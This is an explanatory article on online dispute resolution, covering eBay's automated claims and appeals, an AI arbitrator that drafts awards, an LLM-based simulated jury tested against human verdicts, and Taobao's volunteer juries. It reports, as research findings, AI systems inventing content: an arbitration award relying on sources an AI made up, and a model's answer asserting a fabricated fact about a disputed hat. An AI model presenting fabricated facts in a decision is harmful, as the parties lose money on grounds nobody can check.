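# Online dispute resolution: evidence on combining algorithmic and human decision-makers

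## What online dispute resolution is and who decides in it

Online dispute resolution (ODR) means settling a dispute through an online system, by negotiation, mediation or decision. Most people encounter it when a purchase goes wrong and the marketplace sends them to a "resolution centre", but tribunals and arbitration institutions run ODR systems too. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The UNCITRAL Technical Notes on Online Dispute Resolution*, ODR has no universal definition. The closest to an official one is in UNCITRAL's *Technical Notes on Online Dispute Resolution* (2016), a non-binding text from the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law about low-value cross-border sales. That definition covers any mechanism that resolves disputes by electronic communication, from complaints boards to arbitration.

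This broad definition does not specify who decides. In UNCITRAL's *Submission from the Inclusive Global Legal Innovation Platform on Online Dispute Resolution* (2026), a group of experts distinguishes platforms that exist only to resolve disputes, complaint desks inside marketplaces and social networks, and secure filing systems on which institutions run ordinary arbitrations. The experts worry about independence at the complaint desks, because the company that owns the marketplace also runs the process. On a filing system, the arbitrator does the same job as before, but documents arrive faster. It is harder to say who decides in hybrid systems, where software and people each do part of the deciding.

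### Agreement and adjudication

In negotiation, the parties settle the dispute themselves. In mediation, a third party helps them settle, but the parties still make the decision. In adjudication, a third party decides who is right.

Designers usually put these in sequence. UNCITRAL's *Online dispute resolution for cross-border electronic commerce transactions* (2015), a draft of the Technical Notes submitted by Colombia and the United States, describes a process that starts with direct negotiation on the platform and moves to "facilitated settlement" with a neutral person. It deliberately leaves the nature of the final stage open, because governments had not reached consensus on consumer arbitration, particularly on whether consumers should be bound by a promise to arbitrate made before any dispute.

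Software can work at every stage of online dispute resolution, so calling a process "automated" doesn't specify which stage the software handles. A best-practice study for APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum, recommends algorithmic tools to help the parties settle without a neutral third party. The best-known figure in the field is eBay's, at more than sixty million disputes a year. *eBay's De Facto Low Value High Volume Resolution Process* (Del Duca, Rule and Rimpfel, 2014) describes a process that gets buyer and seller to write to each other and work the problem out. Most of the sixty million are therefore best read as agreements reached with the help of software rather than decisions made by it.

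Software can also mediate. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) reports an experiment in which human sellers argued over a purchase with an AI playing the buyer. Each dispute had an AI mediator, a human mediator or no mediator. Mediators could interject in the chat, but the two disputants decided the outcome.

An evaluation of a system that "resolves" nine in ten cases automatically should first establish how many of those cases ended in agreement. An agreement can still be a poor one, since a buyer may accept half her money back because she is tired of the dispute. But she has no ruling to appeal, because nobody has ruled against her.

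### From auction sites to drafted awards

In *ODR*, Katsh dates the first significant projects to 1996, soon after ordinary people began to use the internet. In 1999 eBay asked his centre at the University of Massachusetts to try mediating between its buyers and sellers. The centre handled two hundred disputes in two weeks, by far the most that anyone had dealt with online. A start-up called SquareTrade then took over the work. Many other start-ups appeared during the dot-com bubble and closed when it burst. eBay brought dispute resolution in-house in 2003 and hired Colin Rule to build its system. In *Designing a Global Online Dispute Resolution System*, Rule (2017) recalls that even 1,000 skilled mediators could not have handled all the cases, so the process had to be as automatic as possible. By 2010 there were sixty million cases a year.

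The European Union opened its own platform for consumer disputes in 2016 and closed it in 2025, after a review found its performance and cost-effectiveness below expectations, as Werneck reports in *New Rules on Dispute Resolution for E-Commerce*. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association and its international arm opened an "AI arbitrator", which uses generative AI to draft awards in two-party, documents-only construction cases for a human arbitrator to revise and issue (AAA-ICDR, 2025). By March 2026 the tool had not yet produced its first award, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). Rule now heads ODR.com, a for-profit subsidiary of the same association, according to Li in *How AI has supercharged dispute resolution and arbitration*. Much of the inside evidence on eBay therefore comes from someone whose business is building such systems, and it deserves the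 same caution as any builder's account.

### Software decides and a person hears appeals

Once a case reaches adjudication, a designer can divide the work in three main ways. An invented dispute shows how they differ. A buyer pays €80 for a lamp. The carrier's record is marked "delivered" and includes a photograph of a parcel in front of a green door, but the buyer's door is white. The driver left the lamp at number 14 instead of number 41. Under the marketplace's terms, the seller bears the loss when a parcel is lost or misdelivered, so the buyer should get a refund.

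Suppose first that software decides. It checks the buyer's claim against the carrier's record, finds "delivered" and rejects the claim within seconds. It has used one field of the record, and nobody has looked at the photograph. The buyer loses €80 unless she appeals, in which case a member of staff opens the file, sees the green door and refunds her. eBay's process for unpaid auction bids works this way, with people involved only on appeal.

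Saying that software "decides" a dispute is shorthand. UNCITRAL's experts cite guidance that an automated system has no independent will and only generates the outcome of a process that a human decision-maker has deployed. When a marketplace's software treats a delivery scan as proof of delivery, someone at the marketplace chose that rule, and it applies to every similar case. Suppose 1,000 buyers a month claim that a parcel scanned as "delivered" never arrived, and 50 of those parcels went to the wrong door. The rule wrongly rejects all 50 claims, and those buyers lose €4,000 in total. If ten of them appeal and win, the other 40 are still out €3,200, and the marketplace has no record of an error in their cases.

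A marketplace can enforce such outcomes because it controls the payment. Outside marketplaces, the same experts report doubts that purely automated "decisions" are enforceable under the New York Convention, the treaty through which courts enforce arbitration awards from other countries. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2025/2647* (2025), the parties before a consumer dispute body should learn in advance if automated means play a part in the decision, and should be able to have a person from that body review the outcome. The rules apply from September 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Directive (EU) 2025/2647 amending Directive 2013/11/EU on alternative dispute resolution*.

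### A machine drafts and a person signs

In the second arrangement, the software writes a draft award, a proposed arbitration decision that binds nobody until an arbitrator issues it. The AAA's AI arbitrator works this way. It does not currently take disputes like one over an €80 lamp, but the same steps could apply. The buyer and seller would upload their documents, the software would summarise the dispute, both sides would check the summary, and a human arbitrator would review the draft award and issue the final version.

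The arbitrator can open every exhibit and change every line, but she may not do so. If the summary reads "carrier confirms delivery" and the draft dismisses the claim, nothing on the page gives her a reason to open the photograph. Automation bias is a reviewer's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. One available sign of it is the override rate, the share of machine proposals that a human reviewer changes before they take effect, though a low rate is just as consistent with good proposals as with inattentive review.

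A mistake is also harder to undo, because the award is binding and the buyer would have to go to court over a lamp. In April 2026 the Superior Court of Québec set aside an award whose reasoning relied on sources that an AI had invented. *When AI Hallucinates the Law* (Lapierre, Rollat and Byk Giroux, 2026) reports that the court held the arbitrator had "delegated part of his decision-making power". According to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, no state court seems to have annulled an award drafted by AI before. That award also had a human arbitrator, so a signature alone does not establish meaningful human involvement, which is review by a person with the authority, information, competence and time to change the outcome.

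### Software prepares the case and a person decides

The designer can instead limit software to administrative tasks and leave the decision to a person. The buyer and seller each fill in a structured form and upload their documents. Software sorts the file and tracks the deadlines. An adjudicator then reads the file without seeing a proposed decision, compares the green door with the white one and orders a refund.

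At fifteen minutes a file, an adjudicator needs 250 hours to read the 1,000 monthly claims. If the adjudicator gets every one right, buyers recover the €3,200 that appeals would have missed, which is less than €13 for each hour of reading. The parties are unlikely to pay for this themselves. Rule observes how difficult it is to convince someone to spend $30 on resolving a $50 dispute. This comparison seems to favour automation, but it weighs hours saved by the marketplace against losses borne by forty buyers.

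Software can also influence the outcome when its role is only to prepare the case. If the form has no place for the carrier's photograph, the adjudicator may never see it. If the seller ignores the notice, the system may enter a default decision, which is made because one side did not respond or did not supply the material. The buyer then gets her €80 without anyone investigating where the lamp went. If the form's first screen rejects every claim for a parcel scanned as "delivered", the software has decided the case, with no appeal.

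The European directive sensibly treats as decision-making any action that influences whether a body takes up a dispute or how the dispute comes out, and it exempts purely administrative and technical tasks. Under this definition, using a form to turn claims away counts as decision-making. UNCITRAL's experts want platforms to disclose "the balance of control between human decision-makers and automated tools", and an honest disclosure would have to start with the intake form.

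### Panels of users

A panel of lay users is a fourth kind of decision-maker, alongside software, staff and professional arbitrators. A designer can use one to hear appeals, decide cases or make any other human judgment the process calls for. UNCITRAL's experts list "community-based decision-making" among the simplified procedures of marketplaces and social networks.

In the lamp case, the jury might be eleven experienced users who see the carrier's record, the photograph and both sides' statements, with names removed. Software counts their votes. If somebody uploaded the photograph, eleven people have a fair chance of noticing the door in it. No single juror can change the result, and the marketplace's rules determine whether the loser can appeal. If the jury wrongly rejects the claim, the buyer loses €80, while the jurors lose nothing. Jurors who also sell on the site have a stake in how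 non-delivery claims are decided.

### What the usual measures count

A decision about the lamp is accurate if it matches where the lamp actually went. Operators seldom know where it went, so they and outside researchers instead use four things they can count or ask about.

- **Acceptance.** The acceptance rate is the share of parties who take up, comply with or do not contest an outcome (a figure means little until its user says which), and a buyer who lets €80 go because an appeal is too much bother has "accepted" a wrong decision. For non-binding decisions the related figure is the implementation rate, the share that the losing side carries out.
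- **Appeals.** The appeal rate is the share of decisions that a party contests, and ten appeals against 1,000 rejections make a rate of 1 per cent for a rule that failed every buyer whose parcel went astray.
- **Perceived fairness.** Procedural fairness is how fair the process seems to the parties, apart from who wins, and a patient, courteous adjudicator can earn high marks while misreading the photograph.
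- **Error correction.** The usual figure is the reversal rate, the share of contested decisions that a reviewer changes, which would be 100 per cent if only those ten buyers appealed, because the other forty never enter the calculation.

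## Choosing which marketplace disputes software may decide

eBay's designers had to make this choice for more disputes than anyone else, and they wrote down much of what they did. Del Duca and colleagues put the typical value of a dispute at $70 to $100: about $75 when a parcel never arrived and $100 when the goods did not match the listing. The familiar total of over 60 million disputes a year is an old number. It is already on Rule's 2010 slides, *Using Technology to Manage High Volume Caseloads*. Del Duca and colleagues repeated it in 2014, while reporting that eBay's transaction volume was growing by about 13 per cent a year. Tsurel, Doron and colleagues (2020), some of them at eBay Research, were still citing it in *E-Commerce Dispute Resolution Prediction*. It is probably a count from around 2010.

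### From complaint to appeal

A buyer's complaint started with a form that asked what had gone wrong and what she wanted done. As of 2014, the policy covered parcels that never arrived and goods that did not match the listing. It did not cover changes of mind, services or anything she had forwarded to another address. The buyer had 30 days from the delivery date to report a problem. The form had no free-text box. Software wrote the buyer's first message from the options she picked, because Rule's team had found that an angry opening usually soured the whole conversation. The seller could write freely, since he already had the money and wanted good reviews. The lamp buyer could therefore tick "not received" at once, but could mention the green door only in a later message.

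The buyer and seller then had three business days to solve the problem between themselves, after which the buyer could escalate the case to eBay. Be Connected's *How to avoid or resolve a problem on eBay*, an Australian government guide, gives the same period. Customer-support staff had 48 hours to decide whether to refund the price and original postage, which was the most the buyer could get. Del Duca and colleagues imagine a phone whose faulty battery starts a fire and burns the buyer's family. eBay would refund the phone, but the buyer would have to go to court for any further compensation. This cap helps anyone who wants to automate refund decisions, because it fixes the cost of a wrong decision in advance.

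Rule's team designed a separate process for unpaid auction bids, to run on technology alone. The seller reported the bid, and the buyer had seven days to show that he had paid, to pay, or to decline. A seller who was still unhappy could put a "strike" on the buyer's account, and too many strikes in a short period led to suspension. This process handled tens of millions of disputes a year. It was hardly a machine decision, because the software let the seller impose a penalty and recorded it without working out who was right. The seller had little at stake. eBay told sellers not to ship before payment, so an unpaid bid cost them only eBay's fee, usually 1 or 2 per cent of the price.

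eBay's software automatically granted every buyer's appeal against a first strike, without telling the buyer that nobody had read it. These made up 98 per cent of appeals. Staff read only the rest, a few thousand a year by Rule's account and tens of thousands in the article he wrote with Del Duca. Even the lower count implies that roughly 100,000 or more appeals a year succeeded unread. The arrangement was cheap and rather humane, since innocent buyers lost nothing and guilty ones were excused only once, but eBay never learned which buyers were innocent.

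A buyer can also take the dispute outside eBay by asking her bank for a chargeback (a reversal of the card payment) or by claiming under PayPal's buyer protection. In a complaint before the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, eBay's payments company maintained that it controls neither whether a buyer does this nor how the claim is decided. An automatic ruling inside the marketplace may therefore not settle who keeps the money. Under eBay's policy, a seller who wants protection in such a payment dispute must normally respond in time and, if she contests it, supply evidence. But eBay may also apply the protection automatically. It can do this without a response from the seller because it then won't ask her for the money, even if the buyer gets a full refund.

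### What the 90 per cent figure counts

The claim that software resolves about 90 per cent of eBay's disputes goes back at least to Rule's 2010 slides, where "90% resolved entirely by software" appears next to "Majority of cases resolved amicably". Later accounts usually repeated the first line without the second. PYMNTS's *A People's Court For Cyber Disputes* reports that 90 per cent of cases were handled without a human, but buyers and sellers did much of the handling themselves. Rabinovich-Einy and Katsh (2013) gave a lower figure, over 80 per cent, for disputes that automated mechanisms resolved satisfactorily. In an interview, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *The Evolution of ODR (video extract)*, Katsh went further and guessed that his first 200 eBay cases took more human effort than the 60 million do now. That cannot be literally true if staff were reading thousands of second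 appeals as well as the escalated claims.

The two lines on the slide do limit how many outcomes machines could have imposed. If more than half of 60 million disputes ended amicably, fewer than 30 million ended in any other way, so machine-imposed outcomes made up less than half of the caseload. Their share may have been far smaller, because those 30 million or fewer disputes also include staff rulings, withdrawn claims and the strikes that sellers chose to impose. Rule did not say how large the amicable majority was.

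Tsurel and colleagues write that people resolve most disputes. This is probably consistent with the 90 per cent figure, because they study cases in which buyer and seller failed to agree and somebody had to rule. eBay mostly used human arbitrators for those cases, so the 90 per cent figure does not establish a realistic target for automated rulings.

### An agent who must follow the same rules

In a 2015 comment in ChannelX's *Computers rule on some eBay UK disputes*, eBay UK confirmed that software decided some claims. The company said algorithms handled cases that met specific criteria, used the same decision process as a customer service agent, and reached the same outcome an agent would have.

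eBay meant this as reassurance, but it says just as much about the agents. The lamp buyer won her appeal only because the member of staff was free to act on the photograph. Take the 1,000 monthly claims again, with 50 parcels at the wrong door, and suppose that ten more buyers lose because the carrier attached some other parcel's scan to their order. All 60 appeal. The agent who opens their files must treat a delivery scan as proof of delivery. She will catch the ten, since their parcels have no scan. She will reject the other 50 a second time, green doors and all, because their scans are genuine and the rule has no exception for the wrong house. Review of this kind corrects errors in the data and leaves a bad rule untouched. If the marketplace then reports how closely its agents agree with its software, the 50 will count as successes.

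eBay's own history has an example. At first, any buyer who collected three unpaid-item strikes lost his account. Professional buyers complained that this was unfair to people who made so many purchases. No appeal against a single strike could have helped them, because each strike might be perfectly valid. eBay had to change the rule, and began to count strikes over a period of time.

ChannelX makes a similar point, that a human working to inflexible rules is little better than a machine. Some sellers who commented on the article doubted that human agents and the software reach the same decisions. One wrote that an agent had assured him by phone that he would win if he escalated, and that he then lost within minutes. This is one aggrieved seller's account, and the agent may not have known the rules. But a marketplace could easily check for such disagreement by having agents rule on a sample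 of cases without seeing the software's result.

Bad policies tend to show up as patterns in complaints, so someone has to look for those patterns. Rule's team noticed repeated disputes over who should pay the postage on returns. They had sellers state their return terms in the listing, and filings about returns fell by almost 30 per cent in the next quarter. The figure is Rule's own and there was no comparison group, but the method is sound and didn't require anyone to decide a dispute.

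### Predicting an arbitrator's ruling

eBay's arbitrators worked through a decision tree, and software could follow its simpler branches. If tracking showed no movement and the buyer had not confirmed receipt, for example, the buyer won. Tsurel and colleagues wanted to get further than this with a statistical model that would give arbitrators a first guess at the outcome.

The researchers collected 72,023 disputes from eBay's US site between 2010 and 2019, all of which an arbitrator had actively decided for one side. They described each dispute using 937 features, covering the type of claim, the price, who escalated, the seller's and buyer's histories and profiles, and the messages between them. They converted the messages into numbers with a separate text classifier, trained on another million messages. The main model built 225 decision trees in sequence, each fitted to the remaining errors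 of the earlier ones, and added up their results to estimate the probability that the seller would win. The researchers tested it on disputes held back from training.

The model matched the arbitrator's decision 86 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for always guessing "seller". Its AUROC was 0.94, which means that, given one case the seller won and one the buyer won, it would rank them correctly 94 times in 100. These results were strong for their day, but the cases were fairly easy because the researchers had left out settlements, withdrawn complaints, partial refunds and default decisions.

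For a designer, the information a model uses matters more than its score. Using only which party escalated first, the model reached an AUROC of 0.79. It reached 0.82 using only the seller's profile, which includes items such as country, city and number of email accounts, and 0.70 using only the text of the dispute. So a model can score well without any information about the disputed item. That may be acceptable for sorting a queue, but it is hard to defend as a reason for taking money from somebody. A seller in a country whose sellers often lose would also start every dispute at a disadvantage.

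An arbitrator does sometimes need to consider a party's history. One buyer paid $142.99 for a phone and claimed that the box was empty. The arbitrator found eight open claims from him about empty boxes and similar goods, and ruled for the seller. That record makes fraud likely but doesn't prove that this box contained the phone.

Accuracy fell from 96 per cent in cases with no appeal to 88 with one and 80 with two. Weighted by the number of cases, these figures imply an overall accuracy of at least 92 per cent, not 86, so they presumably come from a different test run, and the decline is more informative than the levels. There is also no human score to compare with. A team leader told the researchers that arbitrators would mostly agree with each other, and that eBay therefore assigned only one to each case. Yet in many of the appealed cases a second agent reversed the first, sometimes after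 seeing new information. Nobody seems to have checked how often two arbitrators would reach the same decision on the same file.

### VerdictBench and CyberJurors

Language models can process the whole conversation and the photographs, so they are candidates for the disputes that rules and statistics handle badly. *CyberJurors* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests this on cases from a second-hand marketplace where 17 volunteer users vote separately on each dispute and the majority wins. Fourteen volunteers supplied cases they had judged, and the 6,000 of 8,471 records that remained after cleaning form the dataset, VerdictBench. A typical case includes the listing, the chat, several rounds of evidence from both sides with 14 images and sometimes a video, and the jury's vote. The model's task is to identify which side won.

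CyberJurors, the system that the researchers built for this task, runs 17 simulated jurors on a small Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and gives each an invented biography. A simulated juror works in four steps:

1. It identifies what the parties disagree about.
2. It picks the piece of evidence most likely to bear on that question, examines it, and repeats this up to three times for each side.
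3. It sets the two sides' evidence against each other and looks for contradictions.
4. It votes, with guidelines from similar past verdicts to hand.

The simulated jurors then receive a summary of everyone's reasons and vote again. They stop after three rounds, or earlier if more than 80 per cent agree.

CyberJurors named the jury's winner in 72.9 per cent of 2,005 test cases, compared with 63.5 per cent for the best single model, Gemini 3 Pro. Sellers had won 1,258 of those cases, so a program that always answered "seller" would have scored 62.7 per cent, 16 cases fewer than Gemini 3 Pro. Twelve of the fourteen single models scored lower than that program, and they heavily favoured buyers. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy differed by 66.5 percentage points between cases that the buyer won 9 to 8 and cases that the seller won 9 to 8. In one dispute about wear on a second-hand hat, Gemini's answer identified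 the yellowing but included a fabricated claim that the hat was "97% new".

Part of the gap arises because the simulated jurors were given the marketplace's conventions, for instance that used goods normally show some wear, while the single models received only a short instruction to act as a juror and say whom to support. A model without the conventions probably falls back on general ideas about protecting consumers. On a separate set of cases, adding them raised the basic model's score from 54.2 to 58.8 per cent. Structured reasoning and closer examination of the evidence raised it to 67.3, discussion among the 17 jurors to 70.2, and past verdicts to 72.5. Going from one simulated juror to the full jury thus added about five points and required some 17 times the computing. The strongest of the single models date from 2025, and a newer one given the conventions might close much of the gap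 without a jury.

A volunteer picked at random would still match the human jury's verdict more often than CyberJurors does. The volunteers' own votes matched the final verdict 80.3 per cent of the time, though this figure is slightly inflated because each vote counted towards the verdict. When all 17 simulated jurors backed the seller, the system matched the jury 87.9 per cent of the time. Sun and colleagues point out that this is above the human average, but it covers only the system's most confident cases, while the human average covers all the cases the volunteers judged. A marketplace could better use the 87.9 per cent figure to sort disputes, letting the unanimous results stand and sending the rest to people. About one in eight of those unanimous results would still contradict the human jury, and each of these errors would deny a buyer her refund.

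Buyers also fare badly in closer cases. When human jurors had sided with the buyer by 11 votes to 6, CyberJurors favoured the buyer only about 46 per cent of the time, even after its jurors had conferred.

All of these scores measure agreement with a past vote. High agreement would show that software can reproduce a marketplace's usual decisions, which has some value if its users are content with them. It would not show whether the hat was worn before or after the sale. In the 9 per cent of cases that split 9 to 8, the "correct" answer would have been reversed if one juror in the majority had voted the other way. If the marketplace's rules are too hard on buyers, a system with a perfect score will be too hard on them in the same way.

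### Criteria for an automatic decision

Marketplace disputes suit automation better than most. Rule remarks in Pew Charitable Trusts' *Online Dispute Resolution Moves From E-Commerce to the Courts* that they are usually less complicated than the workplace, housing and family matters that reach courts. User satisfaction is a poor guide to which marketplace disputes to automate. Rule (2013) acknowledges in *Quantifying the Economic Benefits of Effective Redress* that eBay found it could raise its satisfaction scores just by paying out more claims. The evidence above instead supports four tests, and software should rule against someone only if the dispute passes all of them.

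1. **A record settles the disputed fact, and neither party controls the record.** A payment ledger can show that a bid is unpaid. Tracking that never moved is good evidence that a parcel has not arrived. A "delivered" scan shows only that a driver scanned something somewhere, so it should not defeat a buyer who says that the parcel went to the wrong house.
2. **The worst mistake is small for the person who suffers it.** The price of the goods is only part of this. One strike on a buyer's account is trivial, but the strike that closes the account may end somebody's business, and a person should look at it first.
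3. **The operator can undo the outcome, and soon.** A marketplace can erase a strike, and it can charge a buyer again if her late parcel turns up. It cannot give a seller back his goods once the buyer has thrown them away, which is what the buyer had claimed to have done in the case that the ChannelX commenter lost within minutes.
4. **The rule is settled, and two people who apply it get the same answer.** The way to find out is to give the same hundred files to two agents who cannot see each other's rulings. Words such as "serious" and "obvious", which run through the second-hand marketplace's conventions, are a warning that they will differ.

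An operator can relax these tests when it pays for the mistakes itself. eBay's automatic first appeals and automatic seller protection both work this way. Neither takes money from a party who hasn't been heard, so the operator only needs to watch for the people who will exploit them. For example, when eBay began refunding fees on cancelled sales, some sellers reported completed sales as cancelled, and eBay had to start asking the buyers to confirm.

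eBay kept people in charge where the facts took judgment. Car dealers complained that buyers threatened them with bad reviews to extract extra value, and one such review could cost a dealer thousands of dollars. Deciding whether a review was unfair took knowledge of the sale and of car repair. So eBay sent these cases in rotation to three outside organisations, whose evaluators worked from written guidelines, and charged $130 a case.

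Disputes over goods "not as described" are a difficult middle category because they look simple and involve little money. Tsurel and colleagues describe one over a handbag. The listing called it large and gave its exact measurements. The buyer had asked about the size before the sale, got no reply and bought it anyway. When the bag arrived, she found it small, and a shop that stocked the brand told her those measurements counted as medium. The arbitrator ruled for the seller because the measurements were in the listing.

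That ruling is reasonable, but a general rule that the seller wins whenever the listing gives measurements could produce wrong decisions. No record shows how big the bag in the parcel was. The buyer might have received a different bag from the one listed, and the rule would still reject her claim. Another arbitrator could also fairly hold that "large" is part of the description, or that a seller who ignores a direct question about size should bear the risk. The money at stake is probably modest, but a wrong refund would be hard to reverse if the bag came back damaged or never came back. The dispute therefore fails on the facts and on the rule, and it is doubtful on reversibility. Software can still ask the buyer for a photograph of the bag beside a tape measure and give it to the arbitrator with the listing and the unanswered question.

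## Sending close cases to experienced jurors

A dispute like the one over the handbag needs human judgment, so the marketplace has to decide who should judge it. Taobao, China's largest consumer marketplace, had its customers vote on many such cases and recorded each vote. Those records show which people handle close cases best and how a marketplace might identify those cases.

### How Taobao's Public Jury works

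Alibaba, which owns Taobao, opened the Public Jury in 2012, and by the end of 2018 volunteers had decided about 16 million cases. *Self-Regulatory ODR in China's e-Commerce Market* (Lin, 2025) lists two main kinds of case: sellers' appeals against penalties, and disputes between buyers and sellers. A buyer with a complaint would negotiate with the seller first and then ask Taobao to step in. If Taobao's staff could not mediate a settlement, either staff or a jury would rule. According to Kwan, Yang and Zhang, in *Crowd-judging on Two-sided Platforms*, the buyer chose which. In 2014 juries decided roughly a tenth of the 7.1 million disputes that Taobao resolved online.

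A juror must have been a registered user for over a year, have a good credit record, and pass an exam for each category of case. Jurors can decide at most 40 cases a day, according to Liu's *You Be the Judge*. They earn points instead of money, and the same number whether or not they vote with the majority. They see the photographs, delivery receipts and chat history with the names removed, and they vote without talking to each other. For most of the period that Kwan and colleagues studied, the first side to reach seven votes won, so a verdict took seven to 13 votes. Taobao then enforced the verdict, for example by taking the refund out of the seller's deposit.

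Accounts differ on whether a dissatisfied party could appeal. Liu writes that either side can ask Taobao's employees to re-examine the case, and Kwan and colleagues also describe appeals to customer service. Lin lists verdicts as non-appealable, but cites rules from 2014, which Taobao may have changed since. Of more than 600,000 cases in the study, fewer than 100 were marked as appealed.

### Comparing buyers and sellers on the same case

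Sellers complained that the juries were biased against them, since about 80 per cent of jurors were buyers. Kwan and colleagues tested this claim using all the transaction disputes that juries decided between June 2016 and February 2018. They count 6.2 million votes by 155,500 jurors on 618,329 cases, though their introduction gives the number of cases as more than 630,000.

The median jury case took 73 minutes from submission to verdict, and the average took over eight hours. Taobao's staff usually needed three to four business days, but that figure comes from Alibaba, and buyers may have sent different kinds of disputes to staff than to juries. In the months when Taobao required sixteen votes instead of seven, the median jury case took 22 hours.

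Nobody knows who deserved to win these cases, so the researchers could not count errors. They relied instead on Taobao's random assignment of cases. Taobao grouped cases into batches at random, sent each batch to a random set of jurors and shuffled the order for each juror. Suppose ten buyers and three sellers judge the same case. The right answer is the same for all 13. If seller jurors back the seller more often than buyer jurors do over hundreds of thousands of such cases, the difference must come from the jurors.

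Jurors who skipped cases selectively could distort this comparison, and Taobao kept no record of skipping. Its managers said skipping was rare and that persistent skippers risked suspension. Sellers cast 15 to 16 per cent of the sixth and seventh votes, whether the first five votes had all gone to the buyer or all to the seller, so seller jurors were apparently not seeking out cases that sellers would win.

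On the same case, a seller juror was 4.07 percentage points more likely than a buyer juror to vote for the seller. About 40 per cent of all votes went to sellers, so the relative difference is roughly 10 per cent. The method cannot show whether buyer jurors, seller jurors or both are biased.

The paper is inconsistent about which cases have the larger gap. According to the abstract, this gap grows in cases decided by a thin margin, but according to the introduction it is 30 per cent higher in clear-cut cases. The results support the abstract. Kwan and colleagues classified each case by its first three votes and measured the gap in the fourth to seventh votes. It was 3.3 points when the first three jurors agreed and 4.5 points when they split two to one. Other definitions of a close case gave the same pattern.

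Experience made a much bigger difference. The gap was 23 points among jurors with no experience and just over one point, about 95 per cent smaller, at the median level of experience. That median is taken across votes, so it describes a juror who had judged more than 10,000 cases. The median juror decided three cases in the whole period, and the same equation gives a gap of about 14 points at that level of experience. The two medians differ so much because the most active 1 per cent of jurors, some 1,550 people, cast over 70 per cent of the votes.

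Biased jurors may quit sooner, which would make experience look more useful than it is. The gap also narrowed when the researchers followed the same jurors over time, so some of the effect probably comes from learning, but this result was weaker and disappeared in some versions of the analysis. Whether jurors learn or biased ones quit matters only to a marketplace that hopes to train jurors rather than just pick good ones.

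Feedback on past cases did not reduce jurors' bias. Taobao showed returning jurors how their last cases had turned out, and those who had seen their own side lose more often than they thought it should came back more biased. Their bias rose by about six points for a typical (one standard deviation) increase in such losses. A marketplace should test for this effect before showing its reviewers how often colleagues outvoted them.

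### Adding more votes

The usual case for a jury is that individual mistakes cancel out. Suppose each juror is right 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The first side to seven votes is the side that would have won a majority of 13, because nobody can overtake seven votes out of 13. The chance that the right side wins is therefore the chance that at least seven of 13 jurors are right:

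P = Σ C(13, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(13−k), for k from 7 to 13, which is about 0.77.

Here C(13, k) is the number of ways to choose k jurors out of 13. A majority vote of 13 mediocre jurors is thus right 77 per cent of the time. With 31 jurors, where 16 votes make a majority, the figure is about 87 per cent.

The calculation assumes that jurors vote independently, without a shared bias. Suppose an unbiased juror would back the seller half the time in an evenly balanced case, but a bias towards the buyer lowers every juror's probability of doing so by four percentage points, to 46 per cent. The seller's chance of winning then drops from 50 per cent to 38 under the seven-vote rule, and to 33 under the sixteen-vote rule, because a larger panel follows the average juror more closely, including any bias. The same bias has little effect in a clear case. If 80 per cent of unbiased jurors would back the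 seller, it lowers the seller's chance under the seven-vote rule only from 99 per cent to 98.

Kwan and colleagues simulated 500 days with 1,000 new cases a day to find out how many real verdicts the bias changed. Simulated jurors joined, left, responded and voted at rates estimated from the data. The verdicts of the actual mix of jurors were then compared with those of all-buyer and all-seller juries. Sellers wrongly lost about 2.2 per cent of cases if only the buyers were biased, and buyers wrongly lost 0.3 per cent if only the sellers were. Kwan and colleagues summarise this as no more than 2 per cent. The upper figure rose to 3.1 per cent when a larger share of cases were close.

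In the study's caseload, 2.2 per cent would be about 13,000 sellers. The percentage is also a limit on only one kind of error, because comparing buyers with sellers cannot detect cases where both misread the evidence in the same way.

### Routing by difficulty

The researchers then used the simulation to test other ways of assigning cases. In their preferred policy, any juror can compete to cast the first five votes. If those votes split three to two, the case is close, and only jurors with at least 54,600 points (equivalent to judging 5,460 transaction disputes) may cast the rest. If all five agree, the case is clear, and only less experienced jurors may cast the rest. If they split four to one, the case stays open to all jurors. About 18 per cent of cases were close and 52 per cent were clear.

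| Simulated policy | Votes per case | Outcomes changed if only buyers are biased | Outcomes changed if only sellers are biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| First side to seven votes | 8.3 | 2.17% | 0.31% |
| First side to sixteen votes | 19.0 | 1.79% | 0.30% |
| Close cases to experienced jurors | 8.3 | 1.28% | 0.09% |
| The same, with clear cases to novices | 8.4 | 1.31% | 0.11% |
| Novices cast the first five votes | 8.4 | 3.35% | 0.34% |
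| Twice as many new jurors | 8.4 | 2.54% | 0.36% |

Sending close cases to experienced jurors cut the effect of bias by about 40 per cent or more and needed almost no extra votes. Requiring sixteen votes per case achieved much less and more than doubled the work. Experienced jurors tend to vote first, so the extra votes came mostly from less experienced ones. Recruiting jurors faster made the problem worse for a similar reason, because newcomers displaced experienced jurors. The worst policy gave novices the first five votes, so their bias counted in every verdict and their votes determined which cases looked close.

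Sending clear cases to novices is meant to help them become experienced jurors, but the simulated benefit was tiny. After 500 simulated days, 2,377 jurors had reached at least the fourth of Taobao's eight experience levels, compared with 2,335 under the ordinary seven-vote rule. A marketplace could therefore leave out this half of the policy and lose almost nothing.

These gains are also small in absolute terms, at most about nine verdicts in every 1,000. They come from a model based on the assumption that experience reduces bias as much as estimated earlier. There is no sign that Taobao ever tried the policy on live cases.

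Early votes can also be unanimous but wrong. In the lamp case, five jurors might read "delivered", skip the photograph and vote for the seller. The policy would classify the dispute as clear and pass it to novices, and two more hasty votes would decide it. The buyer would have had a better chance if one of the five had noticed the green door and voted for the buyer, because an experienced juror could still have picked up the case with the vote at four to one.

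### Software in place of the first five votes

Software could do this first review, much as a marketplace could accept CyberJurors' unanimous verdicts and send the other cases to experienced staff. The Taobao results offer some support for this. They suggest that an easily obtained early signal can identify cases where the choice of reviewer matters, and that a marketplace gains more from choosing the right reviewer for those cases than from adding reviewers to all of them.

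But the study did not involve software, and the comparison may not hold. Five jurors have different histories, so their disagreement is evidence about the case, whereas five runs of one language model share the same training and may agree on the same mistake. A single model's confidence score is a different signal from either, and a marketplace would have to check it against human verdicts before relying on it.

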